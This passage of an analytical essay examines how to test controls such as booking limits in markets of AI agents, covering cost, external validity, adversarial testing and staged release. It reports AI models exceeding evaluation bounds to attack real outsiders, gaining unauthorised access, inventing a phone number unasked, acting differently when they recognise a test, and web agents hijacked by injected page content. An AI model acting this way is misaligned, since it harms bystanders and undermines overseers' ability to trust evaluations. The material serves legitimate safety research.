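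No single party holds the full record either. A customer's agent can record the terms it saw, the merchant may have a signed offer, the payment processor knows the amount and time, and the carrier knows when the goods arrived. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues saw no signed offer before purchase at any of the four merchants they examined closely, so an agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms when it had to decide. Reconstructing one evening of hoarding would take logs from 100 households and 20 restaurants, and a way to match their entries. Many of those logs would contain personal data or commercial secrets, so their owners would have good reason to refuse to share them.

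The logs would also describe transactions in different ways. Google's Agent Payments Protocol requires merchants to sign the checkout they offer, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol standardise checkout between agents and businesses. Card networks have added their own ways to identify agents. Each of these systems produces evidence only where a merchant has adopted it. A benchmark that supports only one protocol would miss agents that get around a control simply by buying through another.

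Testing on live websites also raises the problem of consent. The bots that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues used sent about one request a second, never tried to get past a barrier, and never opened a cart, checkout, booking or login page. Even putting an item in a cart can reserve scarce stock, create a customer record or trigger a message, so the researchers would test those steps only with separate authorisation. These rules are sensible for visiting other people's websites, but they prevent almost any live test of a booking limit.

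The law is unsettled too. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside the accounts of the retailer's customers. Using copies of websites avoids most of the harm to bystanders, but *WebHarbor* acknowledges that other companies may own rights to the sites' designs, trademarks and images.

If a tester asked every organisation for permission, those that agreed would likely be more careful than those that refused, so the test would miss many of the agents that are most important for the control to stop.

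### What the runs would cost

The leaderboard gives a rough price for a large test. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts, each of which is one attempt by one agent at one task, for about $40,000. That is $1.84 per rollout. If each agent in a market costs the same as one rollout, a test with 100 agents, 30 runs per arm and three arms costs:

100 × 30 × 3 × $1.84 ≈ $16,600

The cost depends heavily on the choice of model and software. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, one combination cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. At those prices, the same market test would cost about $5,100 or $47,300. These estimates use September 2025 prices and exclude the work of building the market and checking the results.

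Long interactions cost more because an agent often rereads the whole conversation at every step, so doubling the number of steps can roughly quadruple the text the model processes. Storing earlier text for reuse lowers the cost, but agents in a market also have to read each other's messages.

Rare failures are the most expensive to study. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes roughly 4,700 runs per arm. With 100 agents, two arms come to 940,000 rollouts, which cost about $1.7 million. Even on much smaller tests, Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run of most combinations, so they could not estimate how much the results varied. Participants in the workshop Brookings co-hosted doubted that grants alone could pay for continuing independent evaluation.

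### Partial remedies

Testers can save money by recording the other parties once and replaying them. They could store a restaurant agent's replies and use them in every arm of the experiment, without running that agent again or worrying that its model has changed. This works well if the buyers send the same requests each time. But a control is supposed to change what agents do, and if buyers send new requests as a result, the recording won't contain replies to them.

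Dated snapshots would help with the ageing of benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's environment when it is released, which makes results comparable, but the environment becomes less like the real web as the web changes. A tester could keep the frozen version and add a new one every six months. Running the same control and agents on the old and new versions would show how quickly old results stop holding. The models would also have to stay the same, which in practice means using models with downloadable weights.

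A shared log format would let testers combine records from different organisations. Each organisation could export the time, a coded agent identity, the request, the control's decision and the outcome, but keep its prompts private. A fairly small vocabulary may be enough, since WebPageBench's event log needs only 19 types of event for its tasks. But a common format can't reveal entries that a participant leaves out. To find those, the tester would need to compare both sides' records of each transaction, which fails if the two sides collude.

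Hidden test sets make it harder for agents to look up the answers and for developers to tune a control to the test. Brookings similarly recommends environments that differ meaningfully from those used in training. Anyone testing a control should also keep some attack strategies secret. But outsiders can't check hidden tasks for mistakes. Zhu and colleagues could find the do-nothing loophole because τ-bench was public, so an independent group should be able to inspect the hidden part.

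Results are more useful if they show who is harmed. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores harm to customers, sellers and the platform separately. It tests web agents in a simulated online shop, where some page content is designed to turn the agent against one of these parties. Attacks on sellers succeeded in nearly 60% of runs. Attacks on customers succeeded about half the time, but disrupted the customer's own task in fewer than one run in five. Many customers would therefore get what they asked for and not notice the harm, so a control judged by customer satisfaction could look much better than it is.

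The same experiment shows why complete agent products are worth testing. Wang and colleagues tested two products, each with two models. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attacks' success rate by 27 percentage points in one product and by less than one point in the other. A tester who measured only the models could not have predicted this difference.

Wang and colleagues did not test any defences, and each run had only one agent. But a tester could add a platform filter, connect several companies' products to the same simulated shop, and record every message and purchase between them. The companies would not have to reveal their prompts. The tester would report harm to each group with the filter on and off, and how many honest reviews the filter removed, since those removals would hurt sellers.

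## Whether a control that passes a test works in deployment

Suppose a booking platform tests a limit of one live booking per household in the 20-household market. Four households eat without the limit, and all 20 eat with it. The platform's managers conclude that the limit will also end hoarding among their real customers. They are relying on five premises:

1. The agents on the platform are like the agents in the test.
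2. The agents and their principals have the same incentives.
3. Anyone trying to get around the limit is no better at it than the tester's hoarders.
4. The market around the agents is the same.
5. The agents behave the same way whether or not someone is testing them.

Test conditions never match deployment exactly. A test result has external validity if the differences don't affect how the control works, and which differences matter depends on the control. A per-household limit built into booking software works whichever model the agents use, but fails if one household can pose as three. A warning in the agents' instructions can fail when the model changes.

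### Different agents and different incentives

Two versions of one company's model can behave very differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each reached the last stage of a forbidden attack on an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and a later version, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. A tester who tried a control only on Mythos 5.1 would learn almost nothing about it, because there would be only about three such attacks to stop in 1,000 runs.

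To test a control that blocks actions, the tester can order some agents to misbehave. This doesn't work for ratings, warnings or fines, because they are meant to change what agents choose to do. The platform has to test those controls again with every model that many of its customers use.

Incentives also differ in deployment. Profit in a simulation is a number in the agent's instructions, but a real household that loses money because of the limit can buy another agent, rewrite its instructions or borrow a relative's account. A penalty that works when cheating earns little can also fail when it earns more. In TruthMarketTwin, where a lying seller could lose an $8 stake, honesty paid better once buyers challenged more than 25% of fraudulent sales. If a fraudulent sale earned $9 instead of $6, buyers would have to challenge more than 62.5%. The tester can't know in advance how much cheating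 will earn in a real market, but can calculate the break-even challenge rate for a range of amounts, and the platform can then find the rate that applies to its own market.

### Opponents who learn from their failures

The team that designs a control often also designs the attacks used to test it. It tends to test the weaknesses it already had in mind, which it has probably fixed. It also makes fairly few attempts. If a trick gets past a control once in 100 tries on average, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 18% chance of seeing it work, while a fraudster who tries it 500 times has a 99% chance and can then share the trick.

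In 2025, a public competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Most system-level controls have never been through anything similar.

In a better test, the attackers are people who didn't build the control and who gain by beating it. The builders finalize the design before the attacks begin. The attackers get the control's rules, a budget and the result of every attempt, so they can change their approach after each failure. When they get through, the builders fix the flaw and a new team starts again. The tester reports the harm after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, because a single success rate would depend on when the attackers stopped.

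Even so, the worst attack possible may be worse than any that has been found. One defence of such tests is that a control doesn't have to be unbeatable. It's enough if beating it costs more than it earns, and the platform can also change its rules. This argument is good where attackers want money and each attempt is expensive, but weaker where attempts cost almost nothing or the attacker just wants to cause damage. The platform also can't fix breaches it doesn't notice, and its log shows no breach when a hoarder uses three accounts.

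### When deployment changes the market

Reid and colleagues describe a reservation agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers may be competing for the same scarce slots. The agent may also have to respond faster and face rivals that have adapted their strategies. It might still pass the benchmark, but the benchmark is stale because it no longer represents the market.

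Some changes after a test would have happened anyway, while others happen because organisations deployed the agents. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicted. For example, if people read in a guidebook that a restaurant always has free tables on Fridays, they go there and fill them. Testing a control is also a way of predicting how it will work in deployment, and people and agents react to the control once it is in use, which can change how well it works.

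Suppose the platform sees that the four hoarders book five tables each, while the 16 ordinary households book one each. It decides to suspend any agent that holds more than three tables and release that agent's tables. The data table is based on the assumption that the ordinary households spread out among the restaurants.

| Rule | What each hoarder does | Tables the hoarders keep | Ordinary households that eat, of 16 |
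|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend above three tables, in the test | Tries to book five | 0 | 16 |
| Suspend above three tables, in use | Stops at three | 12 | 8 |
| Suspend above two tables, in use | Stops at two | 8 | 12 |
| Suspend above one table, in use | Stops at one | 4 | 16 |

The test predicted that every ordinary household would get a table, but only half do. If the platform keeps collecting new data and adjusting the threshold, hoarders respond each time by booking fewer tables, from five to three to two, so the threshold is always out of date. The platform needs a rule that still works after everyone has reacted to it. The one-table limit does this here, though it refuses a family that needs two tables for a birthday and gives hoarders a reason to open more accounts.

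Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation compare its agent with a fixed internal baseline and regularly update its test environment to match current conditions. The baseline comparison reveals changes in the agent whatever happens in the market. It is less useful for a system-level control, because an unchanged agent can do more harm in a more crowded market.

A tester can partly check in advance whether a control will work in deployment by letting the agents react to it for many rounds and scoring only the later ones. Repeating the test with 5, 20 and 60 competing agents also helps. If the control works with 20 agents but fails with 60, the platform knows to watch for the number of agents rising above 20.

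### Agents that recognise a test

In July 2026, Mythos 5 exceeded the bounds of a security evaluation that UK AISI was running. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt in the most severe case caused no real-world harm. In that case, the model had described its target, a real person with no part in the exercise, as simulated. This raised the question of whether it would have stopped with better evidence that the person was real.

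Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident to find out. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key action and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied every response, so nothing reached the internet. They separately asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

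The edits changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four edits on average, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it went ahead in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 31%). A prohibition in the user's own instructions might work better than one in a summary.

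Of the seven models in this experiment, only Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead. Testers therefore can't find out by asking agents whether they will respect a control.

A model may behave worse in a test than it would in use if it thinks no real people are involved, or better if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. In the 100 simulated exercises, only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that its conduct might be under test. Newer Anthropic models reasoned this way far more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is better recognition of tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% is also hard to interpret.

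If agents know they are being tested, that weakens the evidence from a control that passes much more than the evidence from one that fails. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, told their agent that they were evaluating it, because success at a task demonstrates an ability whether or not the agent knows about the test. Similarly, an agent that gets past a booking limit shows that the limit can be bypassed, whatever the agent believed. If no agent gets past the limit, they may not have tried.

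When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the simulated exercises, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles. The same was true of GPT-5.5, which never reached the last stage. This gives some support to external controls, because obstacles seem to have stopped models that didn't stop on principle. But a model that behaves well in a well-secured test could behave worse in a setting with fewer obstacles. The evidence comes from the models' own reasoning, which may not be accurate.

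Agents can also mistake a real setting for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A control that relies on agents being careful with real people could similarly fail if the agents think those people are simulated.

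### Testbeds or the open world

Schmidt Sciences and its partners put testbeds first in their call for research. In *Cooperative AI and Governance*, the Cooperative AI Foundation also calls for sandbox evaluations that cover several interacting agents. The case for testbeds is strong because it can be hard to tell from deployment alone whether a control worked. If no agent hoards reservations on a real Friday night, the booking limit may have prevented it, or rain may have kept people at home. In a testbed, the tester can run the same evening again without the limit, and no real diners lose their reservations.

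Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue for adding "open-world evaluations", which are long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, that are run only a few times. Researchers read the logs closely and may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing. One argument for these evaluations is that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train a model on.

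In the first evaluation, an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store. This cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest went on checking for ten days whether Apple had approved it.

The experiment was about the agent's abilities, but it also tested Apple's app review as a control. The agent invented a phone number for the review form without asking the researchers. Apple approved the app despite the invented number, a sound switch that did nothing, and a screenshot with formatting errors. A simulated review couldn't have revealed this weakness in the real one. But one submission isn't enough to estimate how often Apple's review misses such problems.

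Kapoor and colleagues present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, and acknowledge that they are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank models. These evaluations are designed to find the most an agent can do. They are therefore good for finding ways past a control, but poor for measuring how much harm it prevents, because that takes many runs with and without the control.

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main safeguard. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, yet the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed. This is good evidence that a short review can miss concerning behaviour, but weaker evidence against longer tests in a shared environment,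 which might have found some of it.

A control should be tried in a testbed before real use if its failure could hurt people who never agreed to take part. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave models access to the open internet to find out what they could do. This exposed outsiders to the models' actions, and the institute no longer does it by default. Evidence from real use is still needed after the testbed, because no testbed can confirm that its own agents and customers resemble the real ones.

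### Releasing a control in stages

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tests that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, and a combination of simulations with data from real use. For the booking limit, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the platform does | What it adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the market with the limit off and on | Whether the limit can work, and some ways to beat it | Whether real agents and customers behave like the simulated ones |
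| Replay | Applies the limit to last month's bookings | How many real requests it would have refused | How anyone would react |
| Silent running | Lets the limit judge live bookings without blocking any | Current false alarms, and delay under a real load | How anyone would react |
| Small live trial | Enforces the limit in a few towns | Reactions of real agents and customers | Rare failures, and attackers who wait for the full launch |
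| Full release | Enforces the limit widely and keeps testing it | New attacks, and changes over time | What would happen without the limit, unless some towns go without it |

During silent running, staff check a sample of the bookings that the limit would have refused and a sample of those it would have allowed. The results become less reliable after the first booking that the limit would have refused. If the limit had actually blocked a household's second booking, for example, that household might have acted differently for the rest of the evening.

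The live trial should compare whole towns. If the platform limited only half the households in one town, hoarders in the other half could take many of the tables that became free, and the limit would seem to hurt the people who obeyed it. As with simulated runs, the trial needs at least four towns with the limit and four without for any result to be statistically significant. Turning the limit on for some evenings and off for others takes fewer towns, but hoarders may learn the schedule.

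A successful trial doesn't rule out rare failures. Suppose ten towns use the limit for 30 evenings without a cascade of cancellations. Even if all 300 evenings are independent, the true rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, 1,000 towns would average ten cascades a night. The platform should therefore expand in steps, with time to look for problems after each one.

Testing continues after the full release. The platform can plant known violations in live traffic, repeat the simulation whenever a popular model changes, and invite new attackers. If the possible harm is mild, it can also leave a few towns without the limit. Without those towns for comparison, nobody can tell whether the limit caused a fall in hoarding.

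The platform should decide before the launch what would make it withdraw the limit, because the people who built the limit will later have reasons to explain away bad results. For example, the platform could withdraw it if it blocks more than 2% of permitted bookings, if more households miss dinner than in the comparison towns, or if someone finds an easy way around it. The Institute for Security and Technology favours "recurrent authorization" for AI systems. For a control, this would mean that permission to use it expires unless new evidence supports it. Removing a safeguard can also be dangerous, so the platform needs a replacement ready, such as human approval of every extra booking.

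### Who could run the tests

When one organisation runs every agent, it can go through all these stages on its own authority. It should still bring in outside attackers.

Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms shared by several organisations have rules requiring every member to take part in joint tests. All members would see the results. These tests cover only current members, so an organisation still needs stand-ins for future ones.

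Nobody can test the whole system in an open environment. An organisation can have a red team play hostile counterparties, which tests its own defences but not a shared identity or reputation system. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to bring together the parties needed for a shared identity system, but none has taken this on.

In May 2026, scientists, companies and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their recommendations for agents include independent tests in changing, realistic environments, coordination between developers whose agents interact, and reassessment after release. The recommendations aren't binding, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their agents out of joint tests.

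The Cooperative AI Foundation and Brookings held a workshop on similar questions with 40 experts in Paris. According to the foundation's *New Memo*, the resulting memo calls for sandboxes that test agents for conflict, collusion and hostile influence. It also calls for standard agent identities, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability, insurance and procurement rules. The incentives may matter most for joint testing. For example, companies would have a reason to take part if insurers charged more for untested agents.

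The memo also draws lessons from financial markets, which offer a working precedent. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/584 requires trading venues, such as stock exchanges, to provide environments where their members can test trading algorithms. Giving venues this duty is sensible because their operators know the systems and can update the test environment when those systems change. A law could give the operator of a booking platform or an agent marketplace the same duty.

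The precedent has limits. A trading venue has a known operator and registered members, so it resembles a shared platform much more than the open web. Trading algorithms send orders in fixed formats, while agents can bargain, mislead and persuade in ordinary language, so there are far more situations to test. Trading firms also keep their strategies secret, so the test environment may not include the strategies a member will face in live trading. The rule concerns tests of members' algorithms, not of the venue's own safeguards. To test those, a venue would have to fill the environment with misbehaving algorithms and run it with each safeguard off and on. The open web has no operator that a law could require to support either kind of test.
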